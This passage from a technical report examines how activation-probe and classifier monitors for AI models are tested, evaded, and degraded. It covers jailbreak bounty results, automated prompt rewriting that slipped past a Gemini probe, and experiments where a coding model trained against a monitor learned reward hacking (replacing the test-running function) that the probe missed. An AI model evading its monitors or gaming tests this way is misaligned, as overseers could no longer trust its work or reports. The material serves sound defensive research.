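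Constitutional Classifiers++ reports both kinds of test. Cunningham and colleagues tried their probes on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from people attempting jailbreaks, and the best probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks. They kept these people's exchanges out of the training data, so the test was held out and a sensible way to compare designs. But the people who wrote those attacks were presumably not facing that probe. The team therefore also used red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its failures. They warn that relying on synthetic tests alone can lead developers to overfit to a limited set of cases.

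### What the testers should report

A red team's failure to beat the monitor means little without details of the test, starting with what the testers knew and could query. Anyone can download the company's open model, but not its probe or threshold. Testers who see the probe's score after every attempt learn much more than testers who see only whether the harness blocked the run, so their failure is better evidence that the monitor holds.

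The testers' effort matters as much as their access, so they should report their hours, number of attempts, skills and tools, and whether anyone paid them for success. The number of attempts also affects what a success rate means. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting past the monitor, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

The false-alarm rate has to stay fixed at the level the company will use throughout the test, because a monitor that flags every run can't be evaded but is useless. For the same reason, Cunningham and colleagues set their first two designs to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chats before comparing how well they resisted attack.

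An attack counts as a success only if it gets past the monitor and the harmful task still works. Cunningham and colleagues examined two attacks of kinds that had defeated an earlier system. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly without them, 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. Both attacks made the model much less capable, but the gap between them is large enough that a less damaging attack seems possible. A careless definition of success can also inflate the results. When Kramár and colleagues used an automated search to find stronger attacks on their Gemini monitor, the search sometimes found prompts that crashed the server, because the test counted a missing response as a success. They changed the test to count it as a failure.

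At the company, a run would count as a success if it met the written definition of tampering, left the tests passing and raised no alarm before the code was merged.

Finally, the testers should state whether the developers repaired the monitor and whether anyone then attacked the repaired version. Developers usually repair a monitor by adding successful attacks to its training data. The repaired monitor, M′, will probably catch those attacks, but that result measures miss(M′, D(M)), its miss rate on attacks adapted to the original monitor. The company needs miss(M′, D(M′)), the miss rate on attacks adapted to M′, which can only be measured with a new round of attacks. The attackers should face the whole system as deployed, because Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding software could let attacks through however good the classifiers were.

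### When thousands of failed attempts prove little

If testers make n independent attempts, each equally likely to succeed, and all fail, the 95% upper limit on the chance of success per attempt is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n. This is the same formula used earlier for held-out repositories. With 300 failures, the limit is about 1%. The formula suits a random sample of ordinary runs, where the next run resembles the earlier ones.

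Adaptive attempts violate the assumptions that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. An attacker uses each failure to choose the next attempt, so 99 failures may lead to success on the hundredth. After that, the attacker can repeat what worked, and the chance of success jumps from almost zero to almost one. The 99 failures therefore put no useful upper limit on the chance that later attempts succeed.

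This happened to a predecessor of Constitutional Classifiers++, which had two stages but no probe. Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme made 569,000 queries and found no universal jailbreak, meaning a single strategy that gets every target question answered in nearly as much detail as an unprotected model would give. The rule would put the chance of finding one at no more than about 1 in 190,000 per query. Cunningham and colleagues disclose that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for this system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The calculation was correct for further queries like the participants', but the experts made a different kind of query.

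Counting attackers is more defensible than counting queries. If 20 independent teams with the same access each spend 100 hours and fail, the exact formula gives an upper bound of about 14% on the share of comparable teams that would succeed in 100 hours. This bound is much weaker than 3 divided by the number of queries, and it does not cover a team with 1,000 hours.

### Two defenders, two results

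Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both published results of attacks on their own systems, and these seem to point in opposite directions.

| | Constitutional Classifiers++ | Chosen Gemini probe |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Cyberattacks |
| What the system reads | The exchange, while the model writes its answer | The prompt |
| Attackers | People competing for bounties of up to $35,000 | A language model that rewrote harmful prompts |
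| Effort | About 1,736 hours and 198,000 queries | One rewrite for each prompt |
| False alarms | At most about 0.05% of real traffic | 0.7% of ordinary short prompts |
| What counts as a success | One strategy that gets more than five of eight questions answered at least half as fully as an unprotected model would | One prompt that passes the monitor and gets a response at least as harmful as a model without safety training would give |
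| Result | One success, after 30 hours | The probe missed 42% of the rewritten prompts |

Anthropic's attackers had API access to the defended model, sample questions and the rubrics for grading answers. The one strategy that succeeded did not answer all eight questions at the required level, so nobody found a universal jailbreak. The 1,736 hours of effort were a lot for a published test, but less than one person's working year. That figure comes from query logs, so it may leave out planning time.

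Cunningham and colleagues describe this as the strongest result of the four systems they tested, but the ranking is uncertain because it rests on one success in 198,000 queries. Attackers found five such vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries against the two-stage predecessor. If the final system were equally vulnerable, attackers would find an average of 1.7 in 198,000 queries, and about 48% of such tests would find one or none. The comparison with the oldest system is stronger, since at its rate of 13 in 695,000, the chance of finding one or none would be about 12%. Both calculations assume that queries are independent.

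Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind give a much less encouraging assessment, writing that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks". They cite Nasr and colleagues (2025), who argue that achieving such a reduction is extremely hard and perhaps impossible. The difficulty isn't limited to monitors that read activations, since Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the 431 rewritten prompts as text, missed a fifth of them, about half as many as the chosen probe missed.

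The Gemini test may understate what a determined attacker could do. The researchers initially gave the attacking model several turns and told it after each one whether it had got past the monitor and obtained a harmful response. This feedback worked no better than the same number of fresh attempts, so they settled on a single attempt. An automated search for better instructions to the attacking model then raised its success rate from 20% to 26%. The measured rate therefore depends on the effort put into the attack as well as on the monitor.

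Both accounts can be true, because a system can make a broad and dependable attack difficult while many single prompts still get through. An attack that gets two of eight dangerous questions answered would count as two successes under Google DeepMind's criterion and none under Anthropic's. The denominators differ too, since Anthropic's 198,000 queries include all the failed attempts made while looking for a working strategy, while Google DeepMind's 431 are finished prompts. Anthropic also tested a probe together with a text classifier that has access to the answer, whereas the Gemini probe was given only the prompt, in a field where legitimate security work closely resembles an attack.

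Google DeepMind's criterion fits the company's situation better. Someone trying to build a weapon needs many detailed answers, but a single unflagged run can put broken code into the company's product. A report that nobody found a universal way past the monitor would therefore not be enough to show that the monitor meets the company's needs.

### Whether a monitor used in training can still check the result

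During reinforcement learning, a developer may want to lower the reward whenever a monitor for cheating raises an alarm. The model can then get more reward by cheating less or by cheating in ways the monitor misses. Either change reduces the number of alarms, so the absence of alarms after training no longer shows that the model behaves well.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested whether a monitor still works when a model adapts to it, on a problem close to the company's. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on programming exercises in which it could replace the function that runs the tests. Without a monitor, all ten training runs ended with the model cheating. The researchers then penalized responses flagged by a monitor, which was either a probe trained on other examples of deception or a language-model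 judge, but most runs still ended with the model cheating.

Part of the reason is simple arithmetic. A response earned 3.0 for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled, and lost 3.0 if the monitor flagged it. Honest attempts passed about 35% of the time. With a monitor that is right in 90% of cases, the average rewards are

cheating: 3.0 + 0.5 − 0.9 × 3.0 = 0.8

honest work: 0.35 × 3.0 + 0.5 − 0.1 × 3.0 = 1.25

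Before training, the actual probe caught only 51% of cheating and flagged 9.6% of honest responses. With these rates, the same calculation that favored honest work gives a reward of 1.97 for cheating and 1.26 for honest work, so cheating earned more from the start, without any adaptation.

However, inaccuracy cannot fully explain these results. Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors by randomly reversing some of the correct labels. A simulated monitor with 70% accuracy curbed cheating at least as well as the real probe, which had 76% accuracy, although cheating earned more reward than honest work under both. A real monitor makes the same kinds of mistake repeatedly, so training can exploit them in a way it can't exploit random errors. Accuracy before training was also a poor predictor of how well the judges worked. Two of them, Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1, started at about 85%, but models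 trained against them went on to solve 12.7% and 19.4% of the test problems honestly, respectively.

To find out whether training had changed the activations, the researchers compared the probe's scores for the same responses on the trained model's activations and the original model's. In every run with a probe penalty, cheating first spread through responses that the probe already missed. Later the activations also shifted, lowering the probe's score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1.

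In the most worrying case, Wong and colleagues trained a probe on cheating from three earlier runs in the same environment, and it suppressed cheating in new runs too. But in those new runs, its scores for the same text fell by 0.32 (interval 0.27 to 0.36). A probe can therefore succeed as a training signal and be unreliable afterwards as a check. A developer who saw only its low scores could not tell whether the model was cheating less or the probe had become unreliable.

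Dropping flagged responses from training, instead of penalising them, did not change the probe's readings, but the model still learned to cheat in ways that the probe had missed from the beginning. The company would face this problem if it fine-tuned its agent on unflagged runs. If 100 of the available runs contain tampering and the monitor catches 80, the company would still train the agent on the 20 that the monitor missed.

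This is the reason to keep a second monitor out of training altogether. Its scores must not affect rewards, the choice of training data or the choice between versions of the model. Developers can easily break the last condition by accident. Suppose the second monitor has a 10% chance of missing a model that tampers, and the developers retrain whenever it flags a version. If every version tampers and the misses are independent, there is a 65% chance that one of the first ten versions passes.

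A monitor kept out of training may still lose accuracy. In three of Wong and colleagues' runs that used Qwen3 235B as the judge, the judge's accuracy fell by 43%. They then gave the responses to three judges that had not been used in training, and those judges' accuracy fell by 30% to 34%. The intervals are wide, and stronger judges or better prompts might have done better, but the unused judges evidently shared many of the first judge's weaknesses.

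The second monitor should therefore be of a different kind from the first. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on recorded jailbreak attempts, the scores of a probe and a text classifier agreed less than those of two text classifiers did. That favours pairing a probe with a text monitor, although the comparison did not include a model trained against either one.

Wong and colleagues could detect all these failures because their environment recorded every instance of cheating independently of the monitors. Their results come from one small model and a known loophole, and the rates may be very different for a large coding agent. But the company can use the same method with the contradictory tests suggested earlier for labelling. It would run the agent on those tests before and after training and compare how much of the tampering each monitor catches.

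## What a monitor costs beyond its labels

Researchers often recommend probes because they need few labelled examples, and this is largely true for training. A company that deploys a probe also has to test it, read activations from a server built for speed, and have people check the runs it flags. Each of these can cost more than the training labels.

### Few labels to train, many to test

Label efficiency is how few labelled examples a monitor needs to reach a given accuracy. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, which also supplied the high-stakes requests in Gao's audit, is often cited for its result on this. The researchers had GPT-4o write a training set, trained probes on one middle layer of Llama-3.3-70B, and tested them on datasets from other sources, including medical records and conversations about harm to others. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from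 the test setting improved the probes. With more examples, the probes ranked cases better than Llama-3.3-70B did when given the text and a prompt.

However, these 32 labels were added to the synthetic set. Probes trained on the new examples alone did worse, and the synthetic data still helped with 256 new examples. The synthetic data also took some work to make, because particular words in GPT-4o's first attempts gave the answer away. The researchers changed the procedure and used a word-counting classifier to remove the remaining giveaways.

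The researchers did not give the extra examples to their fine-tuned text monitors, so the result doesn't show that a probe gains more from 32 labels than a text monitor would. When trained on synthetic data alone, the probes needed about as many examples as a one-billion-parameter text monitor and fewer than an eight-billion-parameter one. Probes that average over all tokens did best with small training sets, while attention probes needed more data.

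Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam and dishonesty using a few bad examples and thousands of good ones, which is closer to the company's situation. With one to ten bad examples, training on many good examples worked better on average than training on equal numbers of each. Adding bad examples generated by a language model helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but adding too many made the probe worse. If this carries over to coding agents, the company should train on all the honest runs it has instead of discarding most of them to balance the two groups.

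None of this reduces the number of labels needed for testing, because the uncertainty in a measured error rate depends on the number of test cases, not on how engineers trained the probe. A probe trained on ten tampering runs still needs 299 independent honest runs to certify a 1% false-alarm limit, and it must catch 14 out of 14 new tampering runs to support a claim of 80% detection. Generated variants of one tampering run don't count as separate runs toward the 14, because they aren't independent. In the high-stakes study, the four datasets that supplied the extra training examples contain 4,408 labelled test cases.

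Honest test runs are easy to collect, since shadow running produces them and the engineers need to read only those with the highest scores. Collecting tampering runs takes much longer. If the agent tampers in one run in 10,000, a reviewer who reads runs at random needs to read an average of 140,000 to find 14, which takes about 11,700 hours at five minutes each. The company could stage most of the 14 instead, but staged runs may not resemble real tampering. It can't use cases that the monitor found, because those leave out everything the monitor missed.

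### The full account

| Cost | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Reading activations | How many layers and tokens the monitor reads, and whether the model has to wait |
| Memory | The size of the probes and of any buffer for activations |
| Lost serving capacity | How many fewer requests the same machines can handle |
| Engineering | How often the model and the serving software change |
| Second-stage monitoring | The share of runs that the probe passes on |
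| Human review | The number of alarms and the minutes per alarm |
| Wrongly blocked work | The number of false blocks and the time lost to each |
| Retraining | How often the company changes the agent's model |

Over a year, these add up to

cost = F + N·(a + e·m) + R·r + B·w

F is the cost of engineering, labels and retraining. N is the number of runs, a is the cost of reading and scoring one run's activations, e is the share of runs passed to a second monitor, and m is the second monitor's cost per run. People review R runs at a cost of r each, and the monitor wrongly blocks B runs at a cost of w each.

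Research on probes mostly reports a, which is often the smallest term. Gao requires any claim about an alarm rule to state the rule's costs, but he did not measure the cost of reviews or blocks, so he does not claim that any of his monitors would be worth deploying.

### Cheap arithmetic, expensive access

A linear probe scores an activation with one multiplication for each number in the vector. In Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, the vector has 3,584 numbers. The model performs roughly one multiplication per parameter for each token, or about nine billion, which is 2.5 million times as many. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* reports a similar ratio, with probes using about a millionth of the compute of text monitors of comparable accuracy. That figure assumes that obtaining the activations takes no extra compute.

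The model already computes the activations, but they stay only briefly in the memory of the graphics processor (GPU), which reuses the space for later layers. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) explains why copying them can be slow. A fast server records the GPU's sequence of operations once and then replays it with very little involvement from the main processor. It also handles many requests together in a batch, and fills most of the spare GPU memory with saved results for earlier tokens. If a recorder interrupts the sequence to copy an activation to main memory, the server can no longer replay it, and every request in the batch waits.

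Exporting activations from the server also means moving a lot of data. At two bytes per number, one activation from Gemma-2-9B takes about 7 kilobytes, so a run of 10,000 tokens produces 72 megabytes at one layer and 3 gigabytes at all 42. If the probe runs on the GPU beside the model, the server only has to send out a score of a few bytes per token. The company would still need full activations to train the next probe, but it could export them for a small sample of runs.

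### Measured overheads

The overhead of accessing a model's activations varies widely across four sets of measurements. Gao timed the capture of a single layer's activations. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from Ant Group's AI Security Lab, describes a probe that scores text for harmful content and false statements as the model writes. Yu and colleagues built DMI-Lib, a tool that exports activations from any part of a model. In *GATEWATCH*, Spanioli and David (2026) tested a server that runs 1,000 probes at once.

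| Measurement | Model | What the software read | Load | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao | Qwen2.5-7B | One layer, without running a probe | Batches of 1 and 8 | None measurable for 1, 0.067% more time for 8 |
| *SingProbe Technical Report* | Ling-3.0-flash | Three layers, scored during serving | 1 to 32 requests at once | Less than 0.5% more time per token written |
| Yu and colleagues, DMI-Lib | Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B | Every layer, copied to main memory | Up to 16 new requests per second | Less than 10% more time per token written |
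| Yu and colleagues, vLLM-Hook | The same three | Every layer, copied to main memory | 1 new request per second | 5–8 times as long per token written |
| Spanioli and David | Gemma-2-9B | Selected features from all 42 layers, for 1,000 probes | A stress test on one GPU | 2–3% fewer tokens per second |

The lowest overhead figures come from software that reads few layers and exports little data. Gao's captured layer took up 4 to 41 mebibytes, depending on text length, and his timing excludes the probe. SingProbe's timing includes the probe, and the same serving process produces both the scores and the text.

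SingProbe can also score the prompt while the model reads it, which increased the time to first token by about 1–2%. That figure is less certain because the variation between rounds was larger than the increase at three of the six load levels. But it is more relevant to the company, since a coding agent reads many more tokens than it writes and a monitor may need to score tool results.

Reading more layers barely improved SingProbe's detection of harmful answers. The AUROC was 0.965 with one layer, 0.968 with three, and no higher with up to eight. Detection of false statements improved more, from 0.775 with one layer to 0.796 with three. The team chose three because each added layer increases memory use and delay. The company's engineers could run the same comparison before adding a second layer.

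The setups in the two rows for Yu and colleagues export the same data, so the difference between them comes from how the software exports it. DMI-Lib first copies each activation to a reserved area of GPU memory, and a separate process moves it out while the model keeps running. When Yu and colleagues removed the reserved area and timed one step of text generation on a small model, the overhead rose from 5% to 64%. About 95% of the larger overhead came from disturbing the model's computation, and the rest came from moving the data.

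vLLM-Hook is the plug-in by Ko and colleagues, who found that it slowed the model only slightly when it recorded chosen layers and positions. In the test by Yu and colleagues, it had to export every layer, and the wait for the first token rose from 12–34 milliseconds to 152–252. Yu and colleagues developed the competing tool, chose a demanding setting, and cite an earlier version of the plug-in than the one Ko and colleagues describe. Their result is good evidence that stopping the model to copy everything is very slow. It does not show how much the plug-in would slow a company that reads one layer.

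DMI-Lib also slows down badly if the model produces activations faster than the connection to main memory can carry them. With 325 capture points, the model took roughly seven to eight times as long as normal to read prompts. Yu and colleagues reduced the overhead from 692% to 56% by not recording some requests. This is a serious drawback for a safety monitor, because those requests go unmonitored when the system is busiest. The monitoring harness would have to count them as lost coverage.

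Memory used for monitoring reduces the number of requests a server can handle at once. With 2 gigabytes reserved for DMI-Lib, the largest batch that fitted on an 80-gigabyte GPU fell from 124 requests to 116, and each step took 3.7% longer. If both effects apply together, the GPU produces about 10% fewer tokens per second. A company that keeps 50 GPUs fully busy would need five or six more to handle the same load, compared with one more if the loss were 2%.

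### Running many probes at once

A company might want separate probes for edited tests, hard-coded answers, leaked passwords and other kinds of misconduct. GATEWATCH keeps the extra compute and memory for each probe low by making it a short logical rule over sparse autoencoder features, such as "feature A appeared anywhere in the text and feature B did not appear at the last token". The average rule uses fewer than four features. The server computes only the features that some rule needs, and stores little more than whether each has appeared.

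With 1,000 such rules, Gemma-2-9B kept 97–98% of its normal speed and 99.8% of its memory for saved results. When Spanioli and David ran small neural networks or full sparse-autoencoder probes across all layers and tokens, the model kept 66–81% of its speed and 68–72% of that memory. When each probe read only one layer at the last token, every type added little overhead.

These measurements cover only the resources needed to run the probes. Spanioli and David had 48 working probes and created artificial ones to fill out the stress test, and they gave the competing probes random weights at most layers. On 24 text-classification tasks, none of which involved monitoring an agent, the short rules averaged 80.5% accuracy, compared with 83.8% for the best ordinary probes.

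More probes also mean more false alarms. If each of 1,000 probes wrongly flags 0.01% of honest runs, and their errors are independent, 9.5% of honest runs raise at least one alarm. Running the extra probes adds almost no computation, but someone has to read the flagged runs.

The cost of engineering is harder to estimate. DMI-Lib has about 10,500 lines of code. It is public, so the company would not have to write it, but would have to keep it working as other software changes, including the serving program vLLM. Yu and colleagues tested DMI-Lib with vLLM version 0.17.0, and in the same year Spanioli and David built their own system for version 0.30.0.

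### Passing doubtful cases to a second monitor

A cascade screens everything with a cheap monitor and passes some cases to a more expensive one. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, on the probe's score s:

- if s ≤ τ₁, allow the prompt
- if τ₁ < s < τ₂, let the language model decide
- if s ≥ τ₂, flag the prompt

If the language model costs m per prompt and classifies a share e of the prompts, the average cost per prompt is the probe's cost plus e·m. Moving the thresholds closer together saves money, but the probe then classifies more prompts alone.

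The language model can correct only the cases it receives. Suppose that out of 100 tampering runs, 60 score above τ₂, 30 fall between the thresholds and 10 score below τ₁. If the language model catches 90% of the 30, the cascade catches 60 + 27 = 87. Even a perfect language model would raise this only to 90, so lowering τ₁ may help more than improving the language model.

On the Gemini test data, a cascade of a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about one fiftieth of the inference cost. If all prompts cost the same, Flash processed at most 2% of them. The configuration mentioned earlier, which passed about 8% of prompts to Flash, would have cost about a twelfth as much as running Flash on every prompt. Beyond a certain point, sending more prompts to Flash increased the error, which suggests that the probe classified some of them more accurately than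 Flash did.

The cascade's saving is more certain than its gain in accuracy. The chosen probe had a weighted error of 2.64% on its own, and Flash had 2.04%. Kramár and colleagues warn that the error bars of most configurations overlap. They also compared thresholds on the test data, so the best configuration may look slightly better than it is. A company would still have reason to prefer the cascade for its saving if it were only as accurate as Flash.

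Constitutional Classifiers++ uses only one threshold, and its second classifier examines any exchange that scores above it. Cunningham and colleagues report that this takes 40 times less computation than their baseline, a classifier that examines every exchange. Anthropic puts the extra computation at about 1%, so the baseline would have added about 40%. About 5.5% of traffic is escalated, so if the second classifier used as much computation per exchange as the baseline, the total would be only 18 times lower. If the 40-fold figure assumes a similar escalation rate, the second classifier must use less than half as much computation per exchange as the baseline.

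The savings in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* are smaller and would not carry over to the company. The paper's cascade sent the cases with probe scores closest to the median to a second monitor, and averaged the two monitors' scores. It often matched a text monitor at a half to a third of the cost. But half of the test cases were high-stakes, so the median fell between the high-stakes and low-stakes cases. If one run in 10,000 involves tampering, the run with the median score is almost certainly honest, and the company would be paying for the second monitor to check runs that nobody suspects.

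The study does give a reason to use a cascade. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, its best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases, and the best text monitor caught 55%. The researchers concluded that neither was good enough to use alone where false alarms affect users, but that probes could serve as a first filter at a looser threshold. Combining a probe with a weaker text monitor also improved the results, so the two evidently made different mistakes.

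The escalation rate for single prompts can understate how many long runs will be escalated. If the probe escalates each step independently with a probability of 5.5%, 94% of 50-step runs will contain at least one escalated step. The cascade still saves money if the second monitor reads only the escalated step. It saves almost nothing if the second monitor reads the whole run each time, which may be necessary to catch tampering spread over many steps. The engineers should measure how many tokens the second monitor reads per run.

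### Review time at the company

In the earlier example, the company's monitor flagged 80 of 100 tampering runs and 9,999 honest ones in a year of a million runs. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each alarm, the false alarms take about 833 hours and the real ones about seven. Five minutes is optimistic for a run of several hundred steps. At 20 minutes each, the false alarms would take 3,333 hours, roughly a year's work for two full-time reviewers.

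Now suppose a language model reads every flagged run before a person does. It removes 95% of the false alarms, leaving 500, and wrongly dismisses 10% of the real ones, leaving 72. Reviewers would spend about 48 hours on the remaining alarms, and one in eight would be real instead of one in 126.

The company could use some of the saved time to loosen the probe's threshold. Suppose this raises the probe's true positive rate to 90% and its false positive rate to 5%, and the second stage performs as before. Assume also that the language model costs €0.10 per run and a reviewer costs €60 an hour.

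| | Probe alone | Probe and second stage | Looser probe and second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the probe flags | 10,079 | 10,079 | 50,085 |
| False alarms that reach a person | 9,999 | 500 | 2,500 |
| Tampering runs that reach a person | 80 | 72 | 81 |
| Hours of review | 840 | 48 | 215 |
| Cost of second stage and review | €50,400 | €3,900 | €17,900 |

With the looser threshold, the company finds one more tampering run than with the probe alone, at about a third of the cost. It finds nine more than with the cheapest arrangement, for an extra €14,000, or about €1,560 each. Whether the extra spending is worthwhile depends on how much harm an undetected run would do. The probe is useful even though the language model makes most of the decisions, because having the language model read all million runs would cost €100,000 before any human review.

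The result depends on the second stage's error rates, which the engineers have to measure on runs that the probe flags. Many of those runs will contain legitimate changes to tests, which makes them harder to judge than ordinary runs. A language model that dismisses 99% of ordinary honest runs might dismiss only 80% of the honest runs that the probe flags. Reviewers would then receive 2,000 false alarms instead of 500, and spend about 173 hours on all the alarms instead of 48.

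If the alarms block runs instead of sending them for review, false alarms also take time from the people who asked for the work. Suppose a developer needs 15 minutes after each wrong block to notice the problem, explain it and restart the agent. The 9,999 false alarms would then take up 2,500 hours a year, three times as long as reviewing them. With the second stage, 500 wrong blocks would take up 125 hours, although the agent would also have to wait at every flagged step while the language model checks it. The 15 minutes is a guess, and the company could measure the actual time by blocking a small number of runs and recording how long the developers take to recover.

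## How long a validation lasts

Suppose the company's monitor has passed its tests, and three months later the engineers move the agent to a newer version of its model. The probe's weights and threshold stay the same, but the new model computes different activations from the same text. The engineers measured the monitor's error rates on the old model, so those rates may not hold on the new one.

### Why a probe fits one version of a model

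Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to change what it writes, without holding its activations fixed. Suppose a toy model's activations contain two numbers, and before fine-tuning honest runs are at (0, 0) and tampering runs at (2, 0). A probe with weights w = (1, 0) scores them 0 and 2. If fine-tuning moves only the tampering runs, to (0, 2), the probe scores both groups 0 and can't tell them apart. A new probe with weights (0, 1) would separate them perfectly, because the activations still differ in a direction the old probe ignores.

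Real updates usually move activations less neatly. If an update changes an activation from x to x′, the probe's score changes by

s′ − s = w·(x′ − x)

Only movement along w changes the score, so even a small shift in that direction can push honest runs over the threshold.

Training the agent against the probe can also shift the agent's activations, as Wong and colleagues found in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026). They therefore also tried refitting their probes after each change to the model.

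### How often routine updates damage a probe

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and tested the same probes after 12 kinds of model update. Five of these quantise the model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits so that it needs less memory. The other seven fine-tune it with LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Some of the seven then merge the extra weights into the model, and one, QLoRA, trains them on top of a quantised model.

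The probes covered four tasks: detecting harmful requests, high-stakes requests, personal information, and requests that are unsafe rather than ones that only sound alarming. Duan read activations at the last token of each prompt at six layers and trained five probes per layer, each on a different sample. Duan planned to test 2,880 combinations of model, task, update, layer and sample, but completed 2,520 because some quantised versions of Gemma did not exist.

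| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006, depending on the method | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The 2,520 cells come from 84 combinations of model, task and update, so they provide less independent evidence than 2,520 separate combinations would. But the gap between quantisation and fine-tuning is very large and appears in both models.

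The damage also depended on the task. Across all updates, 57% of the cells for personal information had a large drop, compared with 8% for unsafe requests. Safety training left the probes for unsafe requests fairly stable, but training the model to remove personal information did the most damage to the probes for personal information. The company therefore can't tell from an update's purpose whether its tampering probe still works.

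Most of the lost accuracy was recoverable. In 42 cells, Duan trained new probes on the updated models, and they regained a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. That takes labels, so Duan also tried a repair without them. One runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fits a matrix A that maps each new activation onto the old one:

A·x′ ≈ x

The old probe then scores A·x′. In a test of 216 cells, 105 needed no repair, and this realignment repaired the other 111. Duan counted a repair as successful if it regained half the lost AUROC or brought it above 0.70. This criterion is lenient, but the results were much better than it required. The probes for personal information returned to 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. The repair failed when Duan shuffled the pairs of activations, so it depends on pairing the old and new models' activations on the same prompt. The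 company would have to keep the old model, or its activations on a set of prompts, until the repair is finished.

Duan tested small models on single prompts, whereas a coding agent might edit files for 50 steps. The company's probe also scores what the agent writes. In a check of 12 cells, Duan found that AUROC fell by 0.082 for probes on the model's responses and by 0.030 for probes on the prompts, so the main results may understate how much a coding monitor would degrade.

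### A good ranking with a bad threshold

An update can leave the AUROC intact and still ruin the alarm rule. Suppose the scores of honest runs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, those of tampering runs follow the same curve with mean 3, and the threshold is 2.33. An update then moves every score by the same amount:

| Effect of the update | AUROC | Honest runs flagged | Tampering runs caught |
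|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.983 | 1.0% | 75% |
| Every score rises by 1 | 0.983 | 9.2% | 95% |
| Every score falls by 1 | 0.983 | 0.04% | 37% |

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found both failures in public models. They set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced each model with a successor. Replacing the base version of Mistral-7B with its instruction-tuned version raised the false positive rate from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUROC fell by 0.006. Replacing version 0.1 of the instruction-tuned model with version 0.2 reduced the share of harmful prompts the probe caught from 74% to 37%, while the AUROC fell by only 0.004.

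The false positive rate at least doubled in ten of 18 such comparisons and at least halved in one. None of the 18 had a large drop by Duan's definition. The rate doubled or halved in eight of the nine comparisons that started from base models, and in three of the other nine, nearly all of which started from models already trained to follow instructions. The comparisons in this second group are closer to the company's situation. However, Shire and Kim also formatted the prompts differently in the two groups, so the kind of update may not explain the difference.

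A short fine-tune isn't necessarily safer than a long one. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B on three datasets, and in each case the threshold was further off after 25 training steps than after 100 or 400. They ran each fine-tune only once.

The simplest check is to score a stored set of harmless cases with the new model and count the alarms. Across 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer, this check identified 94% of the combinations in which the false positive rate had doubled or halved, and wrongly flagged 11% of the rest. A check based on Duan's AUROC criteria identified 2%. If the rate has changed, the engineers can use the same stored cases to set a new threshold. With 1,000 prompts, this brought the average false positive rate back to within 2% of its target in all nine comparisons where Shire and Kim tried it. A new threshold does not restore any lost ability to detect bad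 cases, which the engineers can measure only on known bad cases.

Realigning the activations does not remove the need for a new threshold. The false positive rate was off its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests with one way of fitting the realignment matrix, and in 13 of 27 with another.

The stored cases must also be clean. When Shire and Kim added the ten highest-scoring harmful prompts to a set of 1,000, the new threshold caught less than 2% of harmful prompts. The company could contaminate its own set in the same way by accident. If its agent tampers in 1% of runs, 1,000 unreviewed runs would include about ten cases of tampering.

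### Probes that carry over to another model

A probe trained on one model's activations usually can't read another's, since the vectors may differ in length and the numbers in them have no common meaning. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, replace the activations with distances. They choose a few hundred example texts, called anchors, and run them through both models. For each new case, they join the activations from all layers into one long vector x and measure its angle to the vector a of every anchor:

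distance = arccos(x·a / (|x||a|))

With 300 anchors, every model gives a list of 300 angles in the same order. A probe trained on one model's angles can score another model's angles without labels from the second model.

On average, the transferred probes kept at least 85% of the original AUROC's lead over chance. The results varied with the task, and were much worse on GPT-OSS-20B, a model from outside the group that Bakker and Louizos used to develop the method:

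| What the probe predicts | AUROC on its own model | AUROC on another model in the group | AUROC on GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe response, BeaverTails prompts | 0.949 | 0.864 | 0.575 |
| Unsafe response, Toxic-chat prompts | 0.875 | 0.836 | 0.669 |
| Correct solution to a maths problem | 0.818 | 0.780 | 0.524 |

The 0.575 is very uncertain because the newer models gave few unsafe responses. The maths result is clearer. A probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself reached 0.787, so the information was in the model's activations and the transferred probe did not detect it. The loss from transfer is also larger under a strict false-alarm limit. In a related safety test, transfer lowered the AUROC from 0.998 to 0.890 and the share of cases caught at 10% false alarms from 99.5% to 76.0%.

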